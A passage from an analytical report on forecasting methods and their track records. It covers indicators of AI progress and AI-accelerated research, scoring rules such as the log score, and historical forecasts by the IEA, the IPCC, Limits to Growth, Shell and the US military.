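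James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. The method starts from an existing plan rather than a scenario of the future. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and pick out those that could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each one, they name a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption is becoming unsafe. They also choose some actions to protect the assumption and others to prepare for its failure.

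A labour ministry's retraining plan might assume that firms will keep hiring junior bookkeepers for five years. A sustained fall in job advertisements for junior bookkeepers, while hiring elsewhere stays steady, would be a signpost that this assumption may be failing. Choosing only indicators that test a plan's assumptions limits how many are needed and ties each one to a decision, but planners get no warning about assumptions they didn't notice they were making.

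In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners first write scenarios, then work backwards from them to clusters of short-term questions with clear answers. No single question can show which future is arriving, so planners choose a varied set of questions that are each informative. The variety helps avoid the double counting described above. Skilled forecasters then give probabilities for the questions and update them.

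These forecasts can provide evidence before the events happen. Suppose the acceleration scenario should have a weight of 60% if some event occurs and 20% if it doesn't. When forecasters give the event a 25% chance, the scenario's weight is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 30%. If they raise the chance to 50%, the weight rises to 40%, perhaps a year before anyone knows whether the event will occur. The planner then relies on the forecasters as well as on the link between the event and the scenario.

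### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding informative questions and measuring their value. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. A conditional tree shows how the estimate would change depending on whether each event happens.

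The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have shut a substantial number of people out of ordinary life. The answer would be yes if, for example, the systems prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's belief. If U is the outcome and c the event, it can be written as

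P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dividing by the initial uncertainty about U gives the share of that uncertainty the question should resolve.

A high likelihood ratio isn't enough to make an indicator useful. Suppose a forecaster gives some outcome a 10% chance. One possible event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 30%. Its likelihood ratio is about 4, and checking whether it happens should resolve 14% of the uncertainty. Another event would raise the estimate to 90%, with a ratio of 81, but has only a 1% chance of happening. Checking for it should resolve just 6% of the uncertainty, because it almost certainly won't happen and the forecaster learns very little when it doesn't.

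Eight superforecasters judged a selection of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nine of 13 new questions scored higher than every platform question.

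The comparison somewhat favours the new questions, since nobody wrote the platform questions to predict extinction. Even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, would resolve only 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. With so few judges, a single strong opinion could push a question up the ranking. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do once the answers are known in 2030.

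The same event can shift different people's forecasts by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. If AI systems shut people out of ordinary life, the superforecasters' estimate would rise about 13-fold, to roughly 3%, and the experts' would nearly double, to roughly 32%. If pathogens capable of causing extinction became feasible, the superforecasters would raise their estimate by a factor of 1.9, while the experts would lower theirs by a fifth. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a likelihood ratio clearly depends on the forecaster's own model of how events are connected.

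### RAND's indicator table

Sarma and colleagues put AI indicators in a table and connect each of them to a question on which experts disagree.

| Area | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks that AI largely does, and its part in new research directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
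| Economic utility | Productivity by skill level, depth of adoption, national statistics | How long will the economy take to change? |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with it | Do returns diminish at very large scale? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Official tests of skills relevant to national security | Can models act on dangerous knowledge? |

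The table's main strength is that it links each indicator to a disagreement, which gives a reason for watching it. But it has no thresholds and doesn't state how likely any reading is in each scenario, so readers can't calculate likelihood ratios from it. The indicators also differ in timing. National productivity statistics would show a transformation only after it was well under way. Training costs are visible much earlier, but high spending is likely in both a steady trend and an acceleration, so it mainly helps to rule out a stall.

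The table's description of current capabilities needs checking, especially since language models drafted the text. It puts leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. An earlier chapter lists February 2026 scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so a planner who used only the table would underestimate how well leading models do on this test.

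Sarma and colleagues want indicators to structure regular assessment, and they warn against using them to trigger responses automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, disagree about what it means when a system reaches it, and can't foresee what response the circumstances will require.

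They also recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering assumptions, such as AI largely automating more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are compatible if reaching a threshold requires officials to review the plan but leaves them free to choose the response. A fixed threshold is still useful because, without one, officials who dislike the news can always decide that the evidence isn't strong enough yet.

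### When benchmarks fill up

A benchmark stops being an indicator when every scenario predicts the same score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, is an example. When it was released in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Another score of 88% would be about equally likely whether progress had stalled or doubled in speed, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

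A model can also score highly because it saw the test questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 did so correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen many of the questions before. Sarma and colleagues favour tests with new or secret questions, and a collection of tests that lose their usefulness at different rates.

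METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it has a similar problem because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the analysis, and did not consider the figures robust. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

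If the threshold separating fast from slow progress is 40 hours, the model hadn't reached it according to the 11.3-hour estimate but was well past it according to the other two. Extending the two trends fitted by Malo and colleagues to June 2026 gives roughly 15 hours in the fast scenario and 5 in the slow one. The lowest estimate is between these values, somewhat closer to the fast scenario. The other two are far above both, so accepting either would require adding a faster scenario.

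The growth rate may be a better indicator than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times are all too high or too low by as much as individuals differ, horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

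The doubling time held up because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the slope. METR may, however, have assigned its stronger human testers to the harder tasks, which would distort the results for long tasks more than for short ones and could change the doubling time too. This is untested, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check. The analysis also doesn't settle the disagreement, described earlier, about which years to include when fitting the trend.

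METR has responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding longer and more open-ended ones. In one test from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, the horizon still appeared to be growing exponentially. These results suggest that a forecaster needs separate indicators for tasks a program can check and tasks that require judgement.

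Data from real work show an even larger difference. Naam estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Horizons inferred from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and Google published data for only one period. Part of the gap exists because METR uses outside testers, who need longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. A trend in internal data would be a valuable indicator, but four months of data is weak evidence.

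### Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

A measure of how much AI speeds up AI research could give early warning of an acceleration. Most of the data come from AI companies. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to the agents, which could substantially change the overall success rate even if the agents had not improved. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. With equal numbers of both jobs, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the jobs, it would be 68%. The overall rate could also hide real improvement, since researchers may hand over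 harder work as they come to trust the agents. Measuring the success rate on a fixed set of tasks would avoid the problem.

Measures of use are weaker still. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that daily agent work per OpenAI researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. This measures how much work the agents did, but not how much it contributed. OpenAI's specialists attributed most of the key ideas behind its latest models to people.

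Employees' estimates of their own productivity are less reliable than either. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's overall pace would only double. People can also mistake a slowdown for a speedup, as the experienced developers in the trial described earlier did when they believed AI assistants had made them about 20% faster.

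The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Given further doubts about what the index measures, METR thought the true speed-up on well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

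If we assume Anthropic's earlier pace was 15 points a year, 1.9 times that is 28.5. In the three-scenario example, this would give the acceleration scenario about 99% of the weight, and the bottom of the interval would give it 74%. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 would give it 6%. The forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand whose models the indicator covers and whether unreleased models count, since Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as one jump with no lasting change in pace.

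A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration could end when spending stops growing so quickly, even if AI keeps getting better at research.

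Outsiders can't do much to resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Even if that justifies the secrecy, the result deserves less weight than it would if readers could examine the evidence.

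Writing a threshold down in advance has not prevented disputes about whether it was crossed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two companies set their thresholds separately, so a forecaster can't treat them as the same indicator.

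## Scoring the two approaches, and how past scenario sets did

A planner can score a set of scenarios against a trend model after the event only if the scenarios have probability weights. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a probability distribution and an observation and returns a number. The OECD's four AI scenarios contain no distribution, so in 2030 people will be able to check whether AI ended up between the lowest scenario and the highest, but not to measure how accurate the set was.

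Checking whether a scenario set contained the actual outcome is a weak test, since a set wide enough to cover everything always passes. A miss is more informative because it means people trying to cover the possibilities overlooked one.

### Calibration, sharpness and the log score

Statisticians look for calibration and sharpness in a probability forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the many events given an 80% chance happen. A forecast is sharper when its range of likely outcomes is narrower. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes the aim as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve. If technologies keep to their trends 60% of the time, anyone who gives every technology a 60% chance of doing so is calibrated,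 but their forecasts don't distinguish a steady technology from one that is about to change.

The log score rewards both qualities. It is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who gave the outcome 80% scores −0.22, and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30. One who gave it 0% scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

The log score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

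p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p. Exaggeration and excessive caution both lower the expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Other strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts in a different order. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score because it is the only one that depends solely on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is also easy to interpret, since with base-2 logarithms a lead of one bit means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the probability the other did.

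### How often a trend has to hold

Suppose two forecasters predict whether each of many technologies will turn out slow, on trend or fast. One trusts the trend and the other uses a weighted set of scenarios.

| Outcome | Trend forecast | Weighted set | Trend's score minus the set's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 25% | −0.92 |
| On trend | 80% | 50% | +0.47 |
| Fast | 10% | 25% | −0.92 |

Each departure from the trend costs the trend forecaster about twice as much as each success gains. If a share s of the technologies stay on trend, the trend forecaster's average lead is

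0.47s − 0.92(1 − s)

which is zero when s is about 66%. The trend forecast scores better only if more than that share stay on trend. At the break-even point neither forecaster is calibrated, since one is overconfident and the other too cautious by about the same amount. The choice of rule hardly matters in this example. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, puts the break-even point at 65%.

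Telling the two forecasters apart takes many cases. If 80% of technologies stay on trend, the trend forecaster leads by an average of 0.193 per case, but the lead in a single case has a standard deviation of 0.555. Over n independent cases, the average lead has a standard error of 0.555/√n, so the lead equals two standard errors when n is about 33. If 70% stay on trend, the trend forecaster is still better, but meeting the same standard takes about 550 cases. With ten cases, the trend forecaster wins if seven stay on trend and loses if six do.

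Real cases are rarely independent, because a recession or a war can push many technologies off trend at once. If the leads in every pair of cases have a correlation above 0.03, no number of cases will make the average lead precise enough.

This kind of scoring can't determine which approach is better from the best-known sets of past scenarios, because there are only a few sets and their makers didn't publish weights. People can still check whether the outcome fell within each set's range, whether a plain trend would have come closer, and whether anyone acted on an early sign.

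### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its scenarios differ mainly in the policies they assume. For years the New Policies Scenario was the most quoted, and the researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted its successive solar projections against actual installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, his graph shows that each edition started from the latest yearly installations and projected that they would stay roughly constant. Installations grew rapidly instead, and the next edition made another flat projection from the new, higher level.

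In random-walk terms, the IEA corrected the level every year but left the drift at about zero. It had the right indicator, yearly installations, but didn't use it to change the expected rate of growth. The long run of errors in the same direction was another indicator, which a forecaster who checked past forecasts against results would have noticed.

A study in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* compared every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 with later data. According to the trade publication pv magazine, it found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that projections of renewable energy, especially solar, were mostly much too low. Solar therefore usually ended up above the range of the IEA's scenarios. The scenarios varied government policy a good deal, but too few of them allowed solar to keep growing at its recent pace.

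The IEA's New Policies Scenario showed what would follow from existing and announced policies, and governments later adopted more. This explains some of the error, but it is a poor explanation for repeating the same flat line, because governments had by then been adopting new policies regularly.

Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 gigawatts (GW) of new solar in 2021. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the firm later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW, entirely above the old range. BloombergNEF had a commercial interest in getting solar right, which suggests that the IEA's errors were not due only to official caution.

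A simple exponential projection would have done much better over most of this period. The world added 605 GW of solar in 2025, up 12% from about 540 GW in 2024, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). If BloombergNEF and the IEA count in roughly the same way, yearly installations grew by at least 37% a year from 2021 to 2024. At that pace, installations after five years are almost five times what a flat projection gives.

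In 2025, however, the flat-line forecast was more accurate. Growth of 37% from 540 GW would have given about 740 GW, which is 135 GW too high, while holding installations at 540 GW gives a figure only 65 GW too low. One year isn't enough to tell whether growth has permanently slowed, but the miss shows why a trend forecast needs an error band, even after years of being more accurate than the experts' forecasts.

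The next few years will provide a clearer test. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports a forecast that installations will dip slightly between 2026 and 2028, partly because of policy changes in China and the United States, and approach 700 GW in 2030. The *World Energy Outlook* for 2025 has two main scenarios, in which installations average 540 and 650 GW a year through 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. In the lower scenario, grid connection problems hold additions at about their 2024 level, pv magazine reports. If yearly installations instead kept growing at 2025's 12% rate, they would reach nearly 1,070 GW in 2030.

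### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

Global carbon dioxide emissions have mostly stayed within the ranges the IPCC has used. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared four generations of scenarios with actual emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018.

| Set | Years covered | Where actual emissions fell |
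|---|---|---|
| SA90, from 1990 | 33 | Above the range after 2000 |
| IS92, from 1992 | 28 | Inside, near the middle |
| SRES, from 2000 | 20 | Inside, near the middle |
| SSP baselines, used since the 2010s | 15 | Inside, recently near the bottom |

The SA90 set missed the outcome because its scenarios didn't cover high enough emissions growth. Two of its four scenarios assumed deliberate controls on emissions, and later sets would treat even the one labelled "high emissions" as a middle path. That scenario had emissions growing by 1.7% a year between 1985 and 2020, and the actual rate was about 1.8%. The set's highest path was therefore a good forecast, even though the outcome fell outside the set's range. A set can also contain the outcome without including any path that resembles it.

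A long-run trend would have predicted emissions less accurately than the middle scenarios did. Pedersen and colleagues report that emissions rose about 19-fold between 1900 and 2018, and by 1.7% a year after 1990. That implies growth of about 2.8% a year between 1900 and 1990. Someone who extended that rate from 1990 would have overestimated 2018 emissions by about 35%. A trend fitted to fewer years might have done better, so the comparison depends on the starting date, as it does for METR's time horizons. The scenario set's accuracy also came from its middle path, which a forecaster could have published by itself.

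Some errors cancelled out in the global total. Outside the rich countries of the OECD, emissions grew faster than the IS92 and SRES scenarios projected. Inside the OECD, they were at the low end of the IS92 range and below the ranges of the two later sets. The sets also did badly on some of the causes of emissions. Energy from sources other than fossil fuels grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2017, while the IS92 scenarios projected 2.8% to 4.9%. The scenarios gave a useful range to a climate modeller who needed only the total, but they could have badly misled an official planning for one region or energy source.

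Early signs were hard to interpret. Around 1998, critics argued that the scenarios exaggerated future emissions. In 2007, other researchers argued that the scenarios were too low, after finding that recent growth was faster than in most of the SRES scenarios that relied heavily on fossil fuels. Growth then fell below 1% a year between 2013 and 2016, and emissions returned to the middle of the range. A planner who had moved most of the weight to the highest scenarios in 2007 would have had to move it back. Fast and slow periods have each lasted several years, so a few years of growth data can fit more than one scenario and have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

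*Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* (Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2020) also found that emissions had followed the middle of the projected ranges for three decades. This record is a reason to give the extremes less weight, which matters to the old dispute over whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. *Reconsidering Paris emissions?*, a post about that study, mentions that many researchers now consider the highest standard pathway, RCP8.5, less likely and overused, but it advises caution about assigning likelihoods because the pace of emissions has changed so often.

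Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, who worked on both assessments, had helped produce some of the scenarios, but the emissions data are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. A more serious limitation is that the agreement covers only the first 15 to 33 years, when the scenarios are still close together. By 2100, yearly emissions range from 3 billion tonnes of carbon in the lowest scenario to 35 billion in the highest, compared with about 6 billion in 1990.

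### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) has the same difficulty to a greater degree. Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term problems. They produced 12 scenarios with a computer model called World3, which linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the "standard run", later known as business as usual, growth stops in the early 21st century as resources become scarce, and a collapse follows. All of the book's turning points come after 2000, although critics have often wrongly claimed that it predicted resources would run out by 1990.

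Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with later data. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) reports that Turner found in 2008 that 30 years of data fitted the standard run best, and that a 2012 update found the same for 40 years. This was a real test of the projections, but it shows only that one scenario fitted better than two others.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, reached a different result using ten variables, a later version of the model and a fourth scenario with twice the resources. A scenario matched a variable if its value was within 20% of the latest data, its recent rate of change was within 50%, and its typical error since 1990 was within 20%. The closest match to each variable earned a point, and tied scenarios earned a point each.

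| Scenario | What happens | Variables it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Double resources | Collapse caused by pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

None of the four scenarios matched the data on food per person or humanity's ecological footprint. Most of the scenarios' values were close to the data, but most were also close to one another. For human welfare, all four were within 4% of the data. The technology scenario received the point for welfare only because its rate of change was off by 40%, just inside the limit, while the next best was off by 62%. Herrington warns that another year of data could change such results.

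The test also covers less time than it seems to. Meadows and colleagues had recalibrated the model to 1990, so its agreement with earlier data isn't a successful forecast. Between 1990 and 2020, the double-resources scenario, which ends in collapse, hardly differs from the technology scenario, which doesn't. The data so far therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether growth ends in collapse, the question that made the book famous. In both scenarios, growth stops within roughly a decade of Herrington's study, so data from the 2030s should be much more informative.

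Whether a plain trend would have done better than the scenarios depends on the curve. In the four scenarios, world population in 2020 was between 5% and 11% below the United Nations estimate that Herrington used, 7.8 billion. A straight line through the estimates for 1980 and 2000 also reaches about 7.8 billion, closer than any of the scenarios. An exponential through the same two points reaches about 8.5 billion, which is 9% too high and further off than three of the four scenarios. Both curves have the advantage of using data up to 2000, but neither could predict a collapse.

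The modellers did act on one indicator. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, concluded that pollution was more likely than scarcity to end growth, and the later books gave more attention to the double-resources scenario. The revision was sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because collapse now has a different cause and a later date. The scenario that avoids decline fitted the data least well in Herrington's count, and governments have not followed it. In 2022 a University of Cambridge talk listing described Herrington as a member of a Club of Rome commission, so a replication by someone unconnected to the club would be useful.

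### Shell and the oil crisis

Shell's scenarios are the most famous example of successful scenario planning. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) recounts from archives that Wack told Shell's managers in September 1972 to expect a break in the oil market around 1975. Wack was right about the cause, but the crisis came two years earlier than he expected, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled after the embargo of October 1973.

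Shell's scenarios of January 1973 included the oil price rise, but the price ended up well above the highest figure in the set. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that this figure was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year after that set, recalls having privately guessed $10 to $12 and says the actual rise was in line with his guess.

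The scenarios still did much better than extending the past. Shell's planning system, the Unified Planning Machinery, projected past performance six years ahead and could not account for a cartel that restricted supply. Putting probabilities on the forecast didn't help either. A Shell study of January 1971 used a probabilistic method and, by Jefferson's account, included no oil prices above $2.75 in 1975 or $3.50 in 1985. That study would have scored very badly. The 1973 scenarios avoided a bad score partly because they had no probabilities attached and so could not be scored.

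One crisis can't show that the method predicts well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on judging forecasts of extreme events, describes the usual practice of ranking methods by their average score over all test cases. Scoring only the crises changes the ranking. In the earlier three-outcome example, a forecaster who always gave 45% to slow, 10% to on trend and 45% to fast would beat both others whenever the trend broke. If 80% of cases stayed on trend, that forecaster would have by far the worst average.

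Shell's planners also made enough forecasts that admirers can pick out the ones that came true. In a January 1977 book, they expected solar panels to become much cheaper but to have no major effect on energy before the first few decades of the 21st century. That forecast looks excellent now, since solar supplied 27% of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, according to pv magazine USA. A year before the book, the planners had included a "nuclear disappointment" case, but they expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, and it came nowhere near that.

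Companies could also foresee trouble without scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), another history based on Shell's archives, mentions a 1967 BP study that predicted the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) would restrict supply. Turnbull adds that other oil companies warned governments too. The whole industry could see OPEC growing stronger, so part of Shell's success came from an indicator that its rivals were also watching.

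The evidence on whether Shell acted on its scenarios is mixed. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, admits that managers could not act on the 1971 set because it listed uncertainties without helping them decide. After a more forceful presentation, Shell decided to warn governments. Wack and colleagues visited them in October 1973, the month the oil embargo began, which left almost no time to prepare.

The investment most clearly linked to the scenarios went badly. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jefferson quotes Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, as saying that the team's work led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices,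 and Gulf bought out Shell's share.

Most claims of success come from Shell or people who worked there. The introduction to Wack's article credits scenario planning with preparing managers for the 1973 crisis, and reports that in 1981 Shell sold surplus oil before prices collapsed while other companies were stockpiling. Jefferson recalls using the scenarios to persuade Shell's chemicals planners that an apparent recovery in demand was only customers restocking. These accounts are plausible and quite specific, but they come from people who helped produce or promote the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* notes that economic historians on Shell's payroll wrote the company's official history, which helped turn the scenarios into a brand. Shell's website has testimonials, including one from the journalist Tim Harford, who says that taking part enriched his writing.

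Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell. Bretton Fosbrook, who traced the method's move from nuclear strategy to business in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), has questioned whether Wack's work affected the company's operations. Turnbull accepts much of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction and that their value lies in connecting strategy, risk management and other parts of the business. Testing that claim would require comparing Shell's decisions before the embargo with those of a company such as BP, which had seen the same danger.

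## How long-range technology predictions have turned out

Few scenario sets are old enough to score, but many old lists of individual predictions about technology survive. People who checked such lists, usually 10 to 50 years later, have reported success rates from 3% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a prediction and as a success.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

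Herman Kahn, who had developed scenarios at RAND, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communications succeeded, but half or fewer did in each of the other eight fields, including materials, aerospace and biotechnology.

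Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, quote Albright's explanation that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had trends to extend. Luck could also make one field out of nine stand out. If each field had 11 forecasts, each with a 45% chance of success, the chance that at least one field got nine or more right would be about one in eight. But later studies of other forecasts found a similar advantage for information technology, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

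Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports that Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy took their "very likely" to mean a 90% to 95% chance. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average log score was −1.31, which is worse than the −0.69 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50% chance.

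Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agrees about the overconfidence but thinks the list still had value. Forecasters can exaggerate their certainty and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. A planner who read "very likely" as "about even" could have used the list well, though nobody in 1967 knew to make that correction.

### Military forecasts for 2020

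Kott and Perconti, senior managers at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts of ground warfare technology published between 1991 and 2000, nearly all about the year 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel. After removing statements too vague to assess, they had 81 forecasts, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

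Ten senior Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates, made 637 ratings of the forecasts in their own fields, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it, even experimentally. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing rating rather than an average, with special consideration for the scientists who knew the field best.

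In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition. The average rating was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts (81%) were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 of them (89%) had identified a line of research that had advanced significantly and was still attracting investment. This last measure is the least demanding, since a forecast can count even if nobody has managed to build the system it predicted.

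Forecasts about information, such as sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, had an average rating of 0.87. Those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and the ones in this group about weapons aimed at visible targets averaged only 0.50. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant whether or not Kott and Perconti counted half-true forecasts as successes.

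Kott (2019) argues in a later essay, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, that measured performance may be even easier to forecast than the arrival of particular systems. He combined data from 1300 to 2015 on weapons ranging from bows to tanks. His main measure was the kinetic energy a weapon could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. This doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards.

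The two doubling times are also a good example of a structural break. Extending the old trend from 1830 to 1890 would have predicted a doubling of the measure, but it rose about 16-fold. Kott fitted his formula to the whole record, so the smooth curve describes the past and doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

### Predicting whether and predicting when

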